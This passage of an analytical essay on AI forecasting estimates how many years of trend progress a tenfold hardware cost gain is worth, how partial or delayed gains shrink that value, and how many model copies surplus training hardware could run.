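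This calculation is simplified, because chip companies already work on several generations at once. AI may have a larger effect by increasing the variety of designs that companies try. If designing a chip and writing its software become cheap, companies can try designs that would never have justified a large engineering team. That would speed up progress but make the winning design even harder to predict.

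### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose a new machine does all the work of AI at a tenth of the present cost, and does so tomorrow. We can express this gain as the time an existing trend would take to deliver it:

years saved = log(10) / log(yearly improvement factor)

| Trend | Rate | A tenfold gain is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation, superforecasters | Halves every 4.1 years | 13.6 years |
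| Price of computation, Cotra | Halves every 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI | Up 49% a year | 5.8 years |
| Effective compute, 2020–2025 | Up 10.7-fold a year | 12 months |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | Down 13-fold a year | 11 months |

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) is the source of the last rate. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks for Epoch AI. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest for new abilities, starting at about 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that slower rate, a tenfold gain would be worth 18 months of falling costs.

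The benchmark trend already includes hardware gains. A company that serves a model on better chips can charge less for it, and the lower price goes into Roodman and Bye's data. If chips improve by 49% a year, everything else must contribute a factor of about 8.7 to reach the total of 13 (1.49 × 8.7 ≈ 13). Hardware then accounts for less than a sixth of the doublings.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to separate the causes of the decline. They found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use to reason. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models with downloadable weights. Anyone can serve these models, so they sell for little more than they cost to run. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the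 remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a price trend can also reflect losses that investors are willing to cover. Another argued that the cost of finished work falls more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, because finished work also needs retries and human checks. Both objections are reasonable, and if they are right, a tenfold hardware gain is worth more than 11 months.

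The rows of the table are useful for different forecasts. A hardware rate is suited to predicting when a given amount of raw computation will cost $1,000. The growth of effective compute is more relevant to predicting when a company can first afford to train a certain model, and the benchmark trend is more relevant to predicting when an existing ability will become cheap. A tenfold gain in chips amounts to most of a decade of progress in a forecast of hardware prices but only about a year in a forecast of capability, because spending is also growing and algorithms are also improving.

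### A late or partial gain

Few new machines will be available immediately and able to run every workload. If conventional chips improve by 49% a year, a new machine's tenfold lead over them shrinks to 4.5-fold during a two-year wait. That remaining lead equals between seven and eight months of growth in effective compute. After four years the lead is twofold and equals less than four months of growth, and after about six years it disappears. A machine that arrives in four years also can't bring forward a milestone that AI would have reached in three.

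The share of the work that becomes cheaper matters as much as the size of the reduction. The table applies Amdahl's law to a machine that cuts the cost of part of the work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of cost affected | Overall gain | Worth, if prices halve every 2.5 years | Worth, if costs fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8.3 years | 11 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 6.0 years | 8 months |
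| 60% | 2.2 | 2.8 years | 4 months |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 years | 6 weeks |

Most of the alternative machines described earlier do only inference, so they would make a trained model cheaper to use but would not directly make the next one cheaper to train. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and generating those attempts is inference. If generating attempts accounts for half the cost of a training run, a machine that cuts the cost of inference tenfold would cut the cost of the run by a factor of 1.8, equivalent to about three months of growth in effective compute.

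Cheaper inference can also lead to better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half the progress on the science test was associated with spending more on each run, and that the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year even as the price of achieving any given score fell. Some of the savings from a new inference chip would therefore go toward longer reasoning, which would raise capability instead of lowering prices.

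A machine that made only training cheaper would also affect inference, because developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a large one, so that it costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut the computation needed for inference about tenfold.

### Surplus hardware and the number of early AIs

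Architecture also affects how many AIs there could be soon after the first one. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted in 2012 that if computation is already cheap and plentiful when someone works out how to build human-level AI, the developer could quickly run a great many copies. They made an exception for AI that needs scarce, specialized machines, such as quantum computers.

A rough calculation shows how large the surplus could be. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days requires a cluster that does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Suppose the finished model uses 100 billion weights for each token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, a copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, so the cluster could run about 3.5 million copies. The true number would be several times lower, because memory speed limits text generation more than it limits training, but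 it would still be very large, and the developer would not have to buy more chips.

The effect on projections depends on which of the three claims about von Neumann machines is true. If special machines are only ten times cheaper to run, the AI can still use ordinary accelerators, but the same cluster supports a tenth as many copies. If the AI can run only on special machines and the developer has 20 that each run one copy, there will be 20 copies until a factory makes more machines.

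Like quantum computers, chips with fixed weights would limit copying, because they could not run a new AI at all. Analogue devices might also limit it, because each one might need separate correction or training. GPUs, TPUs and wafer-scale chips can load new weights within minutes or hours, so the hardware that dominates today allows rapid copying. Most of that hardware is already in use, but its owners could reassign it.

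### How to include a new design in a forecast

A forecaster can account for new architectures without betting on one by estimating the probability that some new design succeeds, how much better it would be than the conventional chips on sale at the time, when it would arrive, and what share of the work it would do. Comparing the new design with conventional chips of its own time avoids counting those chips' expected progress twice.

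Here is an example for performance per dollar over the next eight years. The probabilities are invented:

| Outcome | Probability | Improvement after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| The 49% trend continues | 65% | 24-fold |
| A new design arrives by year 8, three times better than the conventional chips of the time for 60% of the work | 15% | 40-fold |
| Conventional chips slow to 20% a year after year 4, and nothing replaces them | 20% | 10-fold |

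The weighted average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is 22-fold, slightly below the simple trend of 24-fold. Allowing for a new design widens the range much more than it changes the central estimate. Multiplying the simple trend by a manufacturer's claim of a tenfold gain would instead give a projection of 240-fold.

Forecasters can easily overlook the possibility that progress will slow. The trend since 2016 already includes gains from matrix units, stacked memory and other design changes, so extending it assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements of that size. A new architecture may only keep the trend going, so it needs a separate term in the forecast only to the extent that it would do better than those past improvements.

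Error bands can also lead forecasters to double-count. Farmer and Lafond's 20-year band for transistor costs extends by a factor of 35 in each direction. A band that wide already allows for a tenfold surprise, including one from a new design, so adding a separate allowance would count it twice. Their five-year band extends only about fourfold, so a forecaster would need to account separately for a sudden tenfold gain within five years.

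The rates are also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it used fixed values for the price-halving time and algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time. The slower these other sources of progress are, the more years a new architecture moves the forecast. If spending stopped growing and algorithms improved by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, and a tenfold hardware gain would equal nearly three years of progress instead of one. Forecasts for 2050 therefore need to account for the design of future machines, which forecasts for 2028 can mostly ignore.
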